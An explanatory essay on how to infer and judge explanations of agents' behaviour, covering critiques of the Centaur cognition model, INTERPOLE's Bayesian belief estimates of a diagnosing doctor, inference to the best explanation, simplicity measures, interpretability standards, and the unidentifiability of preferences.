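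Centaur gives a probability that someone will choose a particular spaceship, but it calculates that probability with billions of parameters that have no psychological labels to help explain why the person chose it. According to Orr and colleagues, Binz and his co-authors called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in their 2024 preprint. In the *Nature* version, they make the more modest claim that a model that predicts behaviour is a first step towards a unified theory.

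### Critics of Centaur

A model can be good at predicting a person's next choice but bad at making choices of its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with two slot machines. One pays out more often until the odds swap without warning. A participant might play the first machine for 53 rounds and then the second for 47. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, because it is given the participant's actual choice after each round. If it played by itself, it would keep choosing the first machine even after the odds swapped.

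Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the slot-machine task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning program, not from people, so this part of the study gives little direct evidence about human behaviour. For a second task, Namazova and colleagues had data from 31 people. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't do this when it played by itself. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and behaved more like people.

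Binz and colleagues had also run that second task and reached the opposite conclusion. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average in their simulations, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an overall measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues compared how the share of best choices changed with the number of rounds left. A model can match people's averages without matching that pattern, which the task was designed to measure.

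Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested what information Centaur relies on by changing the text it received on the four tasks where it had done best. One version removed the instructions, another replaced them with an instruction to always press J, and a third kept only the participants' key presses. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks with the instructions removed or replaced, and on two of the four with only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. However, it did best with the original text on every task, so it uses more than those patterns.

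The false instruction seems a weak test. The participants never saw it, and their recorded key presses don't follow it, so a model that predicts people well should ignore it. The result with key presses alone is harder to explain away. On two tasks, Centaur was given only the sequence of presses and still beat a model that psychologists had designed to describe how people do the task. Beating such a model therefore can't be strong evidence that Centaur has captured how people do it.

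Orr and colleagues' more basic objection is that Centaur doesn't rule out any behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. If people did, that would be evidence against the theory, but a model like Centaur could simply be trained on the new data and learn the pattern. Block's table has the same flaw, since its programmers could have filled it with any replies they liked. Orr and colleagues add that if Centaur had predicted badly, the fault could have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method or any of 70 billion parameters, and psychologists couldn't have concluded from any of these faults that they were wrong about the mind.

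Binz and colleagues have some counter-evidence. In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. So once trained, the model doesn't predict all behaviour equally well. But the objection is to the method, which would have produced a model of the artificial player just as readily if someone had collected ten million of its choices.

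Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nothing in Centaur reflects even the most basic limits of human cognition, and that it therefore behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment. In their tests, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Bowers and his colleagues also argue that Centaur would teach psychologists little even if it passed such tests, because successful prediction does not imply successful explanation.

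Binz and colleagues offer brain scans as evidence that learning to predict human behaviour made Centaur work more like a human mind. They used the numbers inside Centaur and Llama to predict activity in different brain regions of 94 people doing the two-step task, and Centaur's numbers gave better predictions. Orr and colleagues reply that any system that does well at a task must carry information about the task, and so must the brain of someone doing it. They argue that a correlation between the two might reflect only that shared information.

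Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task but no training on people's choices. These models fitted the choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without the task-specific training could also match the brain scans closely. If such different systems do equally well, their accuracy can't show that any one of them works as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring this from accuracy an "ascription fallacy". They point out that an aeroplane can't explain how birds fly, because it flies by quite different mechanisms. They want a model to share enough of its inner workings with people to be informative, but not to copy the mind perfectly, because a perfect copy would be as hard to understand as the original.

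Centaur's developers have said little in direct reply to these criticisms, and they had not answered Live Science's questions when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, about a newer critical study. One of them, Dirk Wulff, has defended language models in general. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) objects to dismissing such models as "just" predictors of the next token (the next piece of text) without saying which capacity is missing. This counts against one remark by Orr and colleagues, that Centaur performs only one task, estimating the next token. To predict the doctor's next action, a network has to track the lead somehow, so we can't judge from the form of its output how much it has worked out. The rebuttal doesn't address the complaint that Centaur fits anything, or the fact that nobody has extracted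 a theory from it.

The case study at the end of the *Nature* paper is a better reply. People chose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. Binz and colleagues gave the records to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and prompted it to explain the choices. It produced the explanation that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The team turned this rule into a formal model and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so people were much more predictable than the rule implied.

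They then picked out the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In each one, the person had sided with a better expert against the majority. People apparently considered who was more reliable even when there was no tie. The team replaced the two-step rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the score fell to 71.7, matching Centaur's.

This study used Centaur to see how predictable the choices were and where the rule went wrong, but the resulting explanation is the weighted average, which a person can read and dispute. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes this use of Centaur as a way to build more accurate explanatory models. However, the weighted average is itself a fitted model, and its score doesn't show whether people weigh ratings this way in their heads.

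### Networks small enough to read

In 2025, Li Ji-An and Marcelo Mattar, who also co-authored Centaur, published *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* in *Nature* with Marcus Benna. They fitted recurrent networks far smaller than Centaur, with only one to four units, to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. Each unit holds one number that the network carries forward. These networks often predicted choices better than the classical cognitive models, and about as well as much larger networks.

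A network with only one unit stores a single number, such as the strength of an animal's preference for the left-hand lever. A researcher can plot the change in this number after the next trial against its present value, with one curve for each combination of choice and outcome. A textbook learning model moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome, so it gives straight lines. If the fitted network gives a bent curve, the speed of learning depends on how strong the preference already is. Ji-An and colleagues used such graphs to find features of behaviour that the classical models had left out.

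The doctor's graph would be simple. Each negative result would move the number up one step and each positive result would move it down one, whatever its current value, and she would announce when it was two steps from where it started. An analyst could read her rule directly from this graph, but not from the large cloning network.

A small network also rules out more explanations. A network with a single unit can't easily track two separate things, so if it predicts an animal's choices as well as a large network does, the choices probably depend on one quantity. Centaur's accuracy doesn't support that kind of conclusion. But the small network doesn't show what the quantity is. The doctor's lead is proportional to the logarithm of her odds that the patient is healthy, so the graph looks the same whether she is counting results or estimating probabilities. The tasks in the study were also simple,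 with only a few options, and a doctor who weighs many symptoms may need more numbers than anyone can read from a graph.

### The right action for the wrong reason

Researchers can check an explanation properly when they wrote the agent's policy themselves. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) programmed a medic and an engineer to move around a simulated disaster site with 20 rooms. Under one policy, the two explored every room first. Under another, they cleared rubble and rescued victims as they found them, and under a third, they ignored both and followed a fixed route. The language model GPT-4 had to explain what an agent was doing and then predict its next move.

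In one version of the experiment, GPT-4 received samples of the agent's situations and actions. In another, it received a path through a decision tree, which the researchers had trained to imitate the agent. The path consisted of the conditions that had led the tree to the present action. In a third version it received neither. These are the results for the fixed route:

| What GPT-4 received | Identified the strategy | Predicted the next action | Identified the reason for that action |
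|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of behaviour | 5% | 65% | 0% |
| Path through a decision tree | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Neither | 0% | 35% | 0% |

(Zhang and colleagues give 60% instead of 65% in their text.) Given samples of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 detected that the agent moved north and south, and it could infer that an agent in the northernmost row would not go further north. This was enough to predict most of the moves. But GPT-4 assumed the agent was on a rescue mission, and it never identified the reason for the next move.

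Giving GPT-4 the decision-tree path had almost the opposite effect. GPT-4 usually recognised that the agent was ignoring the victims and following a set route, but it predicted the next move correctly less often, because the path contained only the conditions relevant to the current move. Anyone who chose the set of explanations with the more accurate predictions would have picked the wrong set. The samples are small (20 cases per figure in the main experiments), and the fixed route is an extreme policy. When the agents were actually exploring or rescuing, accurate explanations and accurate predictions mostly went together.

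People did not reliably favour the accurate explanations either. Zhang and colleagues showed 29 participants agents at work in the disaster site, with explanations of both kinds. The participants predicted an agent's next move much better with explanations based on the decision tree, but showed no significant preference when they compared the two kinds directly. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but had still rated it at least as highly as the other because it could have been true of a different agent.

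## What makes an explanation the most plausible one

People's ratings are a poor guide to which explanation of an agent is right, so the choice needs another basis. Hüyük and colleagues define the most plausible explanation of some behaviour as the most probable setting of the parameters in a family of models, each of which describes an agent who holds beliefs about hidden states and acts on them.

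### The most probable setting

Write θ for one complete setting of INTERPOLE's parameters, including the error rates that the doctor believes in and the position of her decision boundaries, and D for her files. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the setting once the analyst has seen the files:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / ∫ P(D | θ′) P(θ′) dθ′

P(D | θ) is the likelihood of the files under that setting, P(θ) is the prior, and the result is the posterior. The denominator is the same for every setting, so it doesn't affect their ranking. INTERPOLE searches for the setting with the highest posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

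Suppose the analyst has narrowed the possibilities to two settings for the doctor who waits for a lead of two. In one, she knows the test is wrong 40% of the time, and she announces once she is 65% sure. In the other, she thinks it is wrong only 25% of the time, and she wants to be 85% sure. One negative result would then make her 75% sure, and two would make her 90% sure. She would wait for a lead of two in either case, so both settings predict every choice in the files.

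The analyst can use the test results to distinguish the two settings. If the results are grouped in pairs, the two in a pair agree 52% of the time when the error rate is 40%, and would agree 62.5% of the time if it were 25%. In 26 typical files, 26 of the 50 pairs agree, which is 3.1 times as probable with the higher error rate. The analyst might have read that doctors tend to trust tests too much, and so give the 40% setting a prior of only 20%.

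| Number of files | Likelihood of the 40% setting relative to the 25% setting | Posterior of the 40% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 26 | 3.1 | 44% |
| 52 | 9.8 | 71% |
| 104 | 97 | 96% |

The prior determines the analyst's conclusion when there are few files, and matters less as files accumulate. This is normally desirable, but the results in the files depend on the real test, not on what the doctor believes about it. If she believes that the test is wrong 25% of the time, 104 files will still make the analyst 96% sure that she doesn't. INTERPOLE can lead to this mistake because it uses the same error rates for her beliefs and for the results. An analyst who used separate error rates for her beliefs and the real test would stay at 20%, because her choices are no evidence either way.

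In a simulation by Hüyük and colleagues, the choices were more informative. The simulated doctor thought the test missed fewer sick patients than it really did, and she aimed to be about 90% sure before giving a diagnosis. She tended to announce "healthy" after two negatives. A rival method first estimated the test's real error rates, then put her target at about 70%, which is roughly how sure two negatives should make someone who knows those rates. INTERPOLE put it at about 90%. Both methods reproduced what she did after two negatives, but only INTERPOLE identified her reasons correctly. It probably succeeded because she misjudged only one of the two kinds of error, and so weighed negative and positive results unequally.

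The prior is also a problem, because one that looks neutral may not be. Suppose the analyst knows only that the doctor's estimate of the test's error rate is between 10% and 50%. If he spreads his prior evenly over that range, there is a 37.5% chance that her estimate is below 25%. He could also describe the test by how much each result multiplies the odds, which is 9 for an error rate of 10% and 1 for an error rate of 50%. If he spreads his prior evenly over the multipliers, the chance that her estimate is below 25% becomes 75%.

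Reporting only the peak of the posterior can also mislead. Suppose the posterior gives a 40% probability that the doctor reads the test correctly, 30% that she puts the error rate at 30%, and 30% that she puts it at 25%. In the most probable setting she reads the test correctly, but there is a 60% probability that she trusts it too much.

### Likely explanations and lovely ones

Even if the analyst has the right posterior, he still has to show that the most probable hypothesis explains the behaviour. Gilbert Harman named a similar step in *The inference to the best explanation* (1965), and philosophers have studied it since. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) says that scientists infer the hypothesis that would, if correct, best explain their evidence. For example, an astronomer sees that a star's light has shifted towards red and infers that the star is moving away. The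 movement explains the shift, and the shift is her main reason for believing that the star is moving. Lipton considers this circularity harmless. The analyst reasons in the same circular way when he infers the doctor's beliefs from her choices and then uses those beliefs to explain the choices.

The "best" explanation could be the likeliest, meaning the one that is most probably true, or the loveliest, meaning the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton's example is the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is almost certainly correct but gives hardly any understanding. A MAP estimate is by definition the likeliest setting in its family, regardless of how much understanding it gives.

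Van Fraassen thought the two aims conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), he argued that a better explanation must be more informative, and that a more informative theory cannot be more likely to be true, since it has more ways of being false. *Abduction* replies that this is obvious only when one theory extends another. Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, and it is unclear in what sense either has more ways of being false.

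In the doctor's case, however, one theory adds to another. Suppose we say that she waits for a lead of two because she knows the test's error rates and wants to be 65% sure. This claim implies the four-line list of what she does and adds something about her beliefs, so it can't be more probable than the list. An analyst who cared only about probability would therefore stop at the list. INTERPOLE's accounts include beliefs because Hüyük and colleagues allow only models that contain them. They then use the posterior to choose among accounts that already have an explanatory form.

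They chose this family because doctors do seem to think in terms of disease states. They also showed nine clinicians from four countries the history of an Alzheimer's patient, once as a record of actions and observations and once as a path of estimated beliefs. All nine preferred the beliefs. This is decent evidence that clinicians find such accounts clear, but it can't show that the accounts are true. The encyclopedia cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations.

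Lipton himself thinks that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. Among the qualities that make an explanation lovely, he lists scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity. He also considers whether an explanation accounts for contrasts. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis investigated childbed fever at a hospital where almost all the cases occurred in the first of two maternity wards. Nothing the wards shared, such as bad air over the district, could explain that difference. But medical students went straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward and not in the second. When Semmelweis made the students disinfect their hands, the fever declined in the first ward. Infection by the students explained both the difference between the wards and the decline.

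The belief account has some of this loveliness. Suppose a colleague in the same clinic waits for a lead of three. A clone of her is just another list, but the belief account can explain the difference between the two doctors with a single number, because the colleague might read the test the same way but want to be 75% sure instead of 65%.

A Bayesian can account for such qualities in the prior. The encyclopedia attributes this proposal to Lipton, who thought that people should set their priors partly by how well each hypothesis would explain the evidence. Van Fraassen had objected that a bonus for explanatory hypotheses is redundant if it leaves Bayes' rule intact, and that if it doesn't, a bookmaker could offer whoever uses it a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. An analyst who rewards loveliness in the prior isn't open to such bets, because he still updates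 by Bayes' rule. But he then needs a reason to think that lovely accounts of doctors are more often true, and Lipton admits that it is quite unclear why the hypothesis that would give the deepest understanding should also be the most likely.

### The best of a bad lot

The integral in Bayes' rule covers only the settings in the family, so their posteriors add up to 100% even if every setting is wrong. Van Fraassen raised the general problem in 1989. The explanation we pick may be "the best of a bad lot", and we are entitled to believe it only if we already have reason to think the truth is among the candidates. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, notes that philosophers widely regard this as the most serious problem for inference to the best explanation.

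This could easily happen to INTERPOLE. A doctor might announce a diagnosis as soon as two results in a row agree, without estimating any probabilities. After a negative followed by two positives, she would announce "sick", although positives lead by only one. After a single positive, which is also a lead of one, she would test again.

INTERPOLE's family doesn't include habits of this kind. If the modelled doctor thinks patients' health doesn't change between tests, her belief depends only on how many results of each kind she has seen, and no error rates fit all of the real doctor's choices. But the family does include doctors who think patients fall ill and recover between tests, and so give more weight to recent results. One such doctor might put the chance of a change between tests at 30% and the test's error rate at 40%, and announce once she is 61% sure. After a single positive, she is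 60% sure that the patient is sick, so she tests again. After a negative and then two positives, she is 62% sure, so she announces. This setting reproduces every choice the real doctor makes, and an auditor who trusted it would conclude that the real doctor misunderstands the disease.

Lipton suggested guaranteeing that the truth is among the candidates by adding the hypothesis that all the others are false. According to the encyclopedia, this hypothesis is too vague to predict anything. To use it in Bayes' rule, the analyst would need the probability of the files given that every setting in the family is wrong, which nobody could calculate.

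Dellsén makes a similar point in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, using the example of a burglary. You come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. The hypothesis that somebody broke in explains all this and its negation explains none of it, so the break-in wins the comparison. But any other hypothesis that could explain the mess would beat its own negation just as easily, so you learn very little from the win.

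Dellsén also rejects two other defences. Lipton argued that people who can reliably rank theories must already tend to come up with true ones. Jonah Schupbach argued that a form of inference only has to make good use of the hypotheses people supply, so it isn't at fault if they supply only false ones. Even if Schupbach is right about inference to the best explanation, the analyst would still have a false account of the doctor.

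Dellsén thinks changing the rule is more promising. Lipton and Alan Musgrave would accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough. That requirement would stop anyone from drawing conclusions from the Alzheimer's model, which did little better than guessing. It wouldn't help with the doctor who goes by two results in a row, because the false account fits her perfectly. Theo Kuipers would infer only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than its rivals. This is nearer to the claim of Hüyük and colleagues, who describe only how an agent is effectively behaving.

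Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, requires people to have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before they infer anything, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. An analyst who followed this version could catch the mistake about the doctor. Anybody who watched her for a morning might think of "two in a row", and an analyst who had thought of it would have to compare it with the best setting in INTERPOLE's family. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, so he would need another standard to decide between them.

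### Accuracy, power and simplicity

Attempts to score explanations of behaviour often use three standards, all harder to measure than they sound: accuracy, power and simplicity. An explanation has power if it makes definite predictions about a wide range of cases.

Which model is more accurate depends on how the analyst scores near misses. Suppose one model of the doctor always announces one test too late, while another announces at the right moment in half of all cases and is four tests out in the rest. The second model is more accurate if the analyst counts exact matches (50% against 0%), but the first is more accurate if he measures the average error (one test against two).

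An explanation that would fit almost any behaviour is less plausible because it has little power. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything. The weakness shows up in the probabilities, because an explanation that allows many behaviours has to divide 100% among them. If the zero-reward explanation gives each of her three possible actions an equal chance at every step, then "test, test, announce healthy" has a probability of 1 in 27, or about 4%. INTERPOLE gave the same sequence a probability of 99%.

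Power also includes scope, the range of circumstances in which an explanation holds. One could score an explanation by its average accuracy across circumstances, weighted by how often they arise. Suppose the doctor stops when she is 65% sure, and one case in ten uses the better test, so that a single result is enough for her. The rule "wait for a lead of two" gets all of those cases wrong but still scores 90%. An analyst who weighted the two tests equally would score it at 50%. He also has to know which circumstances matter, and if he has never considered that the clinic might change its test, he will give that possibility no weight.

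The usual way to measure simplicity is by length. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. One can build this into the prior by halving the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. The explanation E with the highest posterior is then the one with the smallest total of

length of E in bits − log₂ P(D | E)

The second term is the number of bits needed to record whatever E fails to predict. Statisticians call this the description length of the files.

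By this method, the four-line list is a better explanation than the lookup table. A typical file contains 4.8 choices among three actions, and recording them without any explanation takes about 7.7 bits. A table with 6,000 rows takes at least 9,500 bits, so it saves space only after more than 1,200 files. If the four-line list takes 200 bits, it saves space after about 26 files. The list keeps its advantage over the table however many files are added, because the two predict her choices equally well and the list is thousands of bits shorter.

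But a rule's length depends on the language, so which of two rules is simpler can depend on it too. For example, one rule might be "announce when one kind of result leads by two" and another "announce when two results in a row agree". If the language has a word LEAD for the number of negatives minus the number of positives, the first rule is "LEAD is 2 or −2". The second is "LEAD now minus LEAD two tests ago is 2 or −2", which is longer. If the language instead has a word RUN for how many times in a row the latest result has come up, the second rule is "RUN is 2". The first is now longer, because stating it means adding up all the runs of negatives, subtracting all the runs of positives and checking whether the total is 2 or −2.

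In this case the files would settle the matter, because the two rules predict different choices. When the files can't settle it, we choose the simpler rule, but which rule is simpler can depend on the language they are written in. Computer scientists have shown that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, a translation program of fixed length lets one imitate the other, so changing the language can change a measured length only by a limited amount. This helps when explanations run to millions of bits, but for two short rules about a doctor, the translation program could easily be longer than both. Lipton reports that some philosophers doubt for this kind of reason whether simplicity is a property of hypotheses or only of the way people formulate them.

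### When the simpler account is not the true one

Suppose the doctor actually works out a probability after each result and compares it with 65%. The list gives exactly the same choices in the old clinic, and it is shorter. By the three standards, then, the list is a better explanation of her behaviour than a correct description of her thinking is.

On one view, an explanation of behaviour only has to account for the behaviour, so if a simpler program does that as well as a robot's actual program, Occam's razor favours the simpler one. Someone who wants to predict the robot doesn't usually care about its operating system, and simulating its actual program may be wasteful.

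A wider scope would reveal the true explanation in the doctor's case, because the list fails with the better test, but it can't always do so. One doctor might track the odds and multiply them by 1.5 after each negative result, while another tracks the logarithm of the odds and adds a fixed amount. If both calculate correctly, they will make the same choices with any test, and by the three standards, the most plausible explanation of both doctors would be whichever procedure is shorter to write down. The difference may not matter to an auditor, but it would matter a great deal to a psychologist who wants to know how doctors reason, and she couldn't detect it from any amount of behaviour in the clinic.

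The three standards also leave out causes. If the doctor always asks for the next file before she announces, a rule that predicts her announcements from those requests could beat the belief account on all three standards, even though the requests don't cause the announcements. An analyst could treat causation as a kind of scope by counting cases in which somebody hands her the next file unasked, but would need to know what she would do in those cases, and her ordinary files don't contain any.

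### Explanations of neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks can look inside the agent, which changes the standards they can apply to explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes standards for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Its motivating example is two studies of networks trained on the same algorithmic task. The studies proposed contradictory mechanisms, and both explanations had appeared valid.

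Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish whether an explanation is valid from whether it is good. To be valid, it must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace an unbroken chain of causes and make predictions that could turn out false. A short program that gives the right outputs but doesn't correspond to anything in the network is therefore invalid, however simple it is. The rule about the next file would fail too, because it leaves out the cause.

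An explanation can be valid without being good. For any output, one can write down every calculation the network performed to produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this record valid and completely accurate, but not a good explanation, because it is as complicated as the network and treats each input separately. To rank valid explanations, they collect "explanatory virtues" from several philosophical traditions and give most of them a formula. Accuracy is the probability of the known data given the explanation, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Fruitfulness is the same quantity for data obtained after the explanation was devised.

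They also measure how well an explanation ties separate observations together, which they call co-explanation:

log [ P(all the data | E) / ∏ᵢ P(data point i | E) ]

For example, each of the doctor's test results has a 50% chance of being negative on its own, so two independent negatives would have a probability of 0.25. If both results come from one patient who is either healthy or sick, the probability is 0.26 with the poor test and 0.41 with a test that is wrong 10% of the time. The patient's hidden state accounts for the increase over 0.25, which is 0.01 with the poor test and 0.16 with the better one.

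Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that three definitions of simplicity may rank explanations differently. Parsimony depends on how many things an explanation assumes to exist, conciseness is its description length, and the third is Kolmogorov complexity. The lookup table could be more parsimonious than the belief account, because it assumes only a table, whereas the belief account assumes a belief, a way of updating it and a boundary. But the table's description is much longer.

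The choice of simplicity measure has practical consequences. Sparse autoencoders are used to break a network's internal activity down into features that people can interpret, and researchers usually measure the simplicity of the result by how few features are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length solved several problems, including the tool's tendency to split one feature into many. The evidence comes from Ayonrinde's own earlier work, so independent confirmation would be useful.

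They rate a method called compact proofs most highly. A researcher turns an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed figure or a proof that takes less computation to check, so the method measures accuracy and simplicity together. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger networks. The method also doesn't apply to a human doctor, because there is no artificial network to write the proof about.

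Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true, all else being equal, but they refer readers elsewhere for the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the usual theoretical virtues is currently particularly well understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important, but they don't fix how much each virtue should count, and they let researchers with different purposes make different trade-offs.

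"Hard to vary" comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if people can't easily adjust it to suit whatever they observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as a peak in

log P(data | E) − complexity of E

so that any small change makes the explanation less accurate or more complicated. The doctor's rule of waiting for a lead of two passes easily, since changing "two" to "three" would make it wrong about every file. The belief account does worse. An analyst could move her boundary from 65% to 62% or 68%, and it would still predict the same choices.

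## When different explanations fit the same choices

Moving the doctor's boundary by a few points hardly changes the account of her. But the analyst can also keep the same predictions while describing a different kind of doctor, such as one who misunderstands the test or one who hopes to get the diagnosis wrong.

### Two doctors who stop at the same moment

Two doctors start every case 50% sure that the patient is healthy, and both announce "healthy" after two negative results. Their test comes back positive for 40% of healthy patients and misses 40% of sick ones. The informed doctor knows both error rates and wants to be 69% sure before announcing "healthy". The trusting doctor knows the first rate but believes that the test misses only 20% of sick patients, and she wants to be 90% sure.

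As before, the informed doctor's odds on "healthy" rise by a factor of 1.5 with each negative and fall by the same factor with each positive. The trusting doctor thinks a negative is 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as likely from a healthy patient as from a sick one, so her odds triple with each negative. She thinks a positive is 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as likely from a sick patient as from a healthy one, so her odds halve with each positive.

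| Results so far | Informed doctor's odds on "healthy" | Trusting doctor's odds on "healthy" | Who announces "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | 1.5 (60%) | 3 (75%) | Neither |
| − − | 2.25 (69%) | 9 (90%) | Both |
| + − − − | 2.25 (69%) | 13.5 (93%) | Both |
| + − + − − − | 2.25 (69%) | 20.3 (95%) | Both |
| + − + − + − − | 1.5 (60%) | 10.1 (91%) | Only the trusting doctor |

For the trusting doctor, a positive and a negative no longer cancel out, and each such pair raises her odds that the patient is healthy by half. One or two pairs followed by a negative still leave her less than 90% sure, but three pairs and a negative are enough. So the doctors agree on when to announce "healthy" as long as the history contains fewer than three positives.

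Only 11% of the informed doctor's cases reach a seventh test, and the result is negative in half of those. So in about one file in 18, she would test again when the trusting doctor would have stopped. A single such file would distinguish the two doctors if doctors always acted consistently, but the analyst needs many if they sometimes act out of character. In a database like the Alzheimer's one, with about three visits per patient, he would never see such a file.

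The difference may show up sooner in announcements of "sick". After two positives, the informed doctor is 69% sure that the patient is sict, and the trusting doctor is 80% sure. If the trusting doctor also wants to be 90% sure before announcing "sick", she needs four positives in a row, and the two doctors act differently in the quarter of all cases that begin with two positives. If 72% is enough for her, they don't act differently until the sixth test.

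Parameters are identifiable if the data could in principle single them out. With enough files, the analyst could tell the informed doctor from the trusting one by their choices. He could never identify the parameters of the doctor in the previous section who put both error rates at 25%, because her choices reveal only the lead she waits for.

### A simulated doctor who trusts the test too much

The trusting doctor has the same beliefs and 90% target as the simulated doctor in the previous section. INTERPOLE recovered that simulated doctor's target, while a rival method's estimate was far too low. Hüyük and colleagues trained each method on 1,000 of her cases.

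| Method | Belief mismatch (thousandths) | Policy mismatch (thousandths) | Stopping-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.14 |
| Cloning network | none to measure | 191.8 | 2.22 |
| Environment and reward together | 84.9 | 62.8 | 3.12 |
| Environment, then reward | 83.2 | 144.0 | 3.46 |
| Environment, then mean vectors | 83.2 | 125.4 | 3.80 |

The cloning network closed cases at almost the same times as INTERPOLE, but its policy mismatch was about 100 times as large. The three methods that tried to estimate the real error rates had more than 20 times INTERPOLE's belief mismatch, as one would expect, since the doctor was wrong about those rates.

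INTERPOLE's belief mismatch was six times as large as it had been for doctors with correct beliefs, even though INTERPOLE had ten times as many cases to learn from. This may be because the model has to fit both the doctor's choices and the test results, which requires a compromise between them.

Hüyük and colleagues also helped it by supplying the doctor's starting belief. They explain in an appendix that they did this because in training they had run into "invariances" between that belief and the error rates, meaning that a change in one could make up for a change in the other.

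For example, a third doctor might know the real error rates and want to be 90% sure, but assume that four patients in five are healthy before she tests them. Her odds start at 4, and two negatives bring them to 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, which is 90%. She announces "healthy" whenever negatives lead by two, as the informed doctor does, however many tests she has run. So even an analyst who knew that a doctor wanted to be 90% sure couldn't conclude that she was wrong about the test's error rates just because she stopped after two negatives. She might instead overestimate how many of her patients are healthy. A hospital can look up how many of its patients turned out to be sick, but the doctor may have believed something different.

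The simulation is still good evidence that INTERPOLE can distinguish a trusting doctor from an informed one when it is given the doctor's initial belief, but with a real doctor, someone has to guess that belief.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

All these doctors use Bayes' rule and want to be right. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without assuming such things about an agent. They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They suppose the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more files wouldn't help.

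Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. If we assume nothing about how the doctor plans, her choices don't rule out any goal.

The natural response is that such planners are contrived, and that a preference for simple explanations would get rid of them. Armstrong and Mindermann constructed three pairs to show that it doesn't. Applied to the doctor with the four-line list, they look like this:

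- She wants nothing at all, since every action has a reward of zero, and follows the list by rote.
- She gets 1 unit for doing what the list prescribes and nothing for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She announces "healthy" after two negatives because that is what she likes doing after two negatives.
- She loses 1 unit for doing what the list prescribes and nothing for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

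They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as in the previous section. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the list, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the list. Each of the three pairs consists of the list and a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum.

A fourth pair consists of the sensible account and a version that reverses both the doctor's goals and her planning. In the sensible account, she loses 1 unit for each test and 40 for each wrong announcement, and she plans well. In the reversed one, she gains those amounts instead, but she plans as badly as possible. Announcing at once would earn her an average of 20.0 units, but she waits for a lead of two, which earns her 16.2, the lowest average available. The two accounts predict the same choices in every case, and they are about equally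 simple because the two reversals add hardly any code.

These results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could invent a language that shortens the true account to a single symbol, but they would already have to know the true account.

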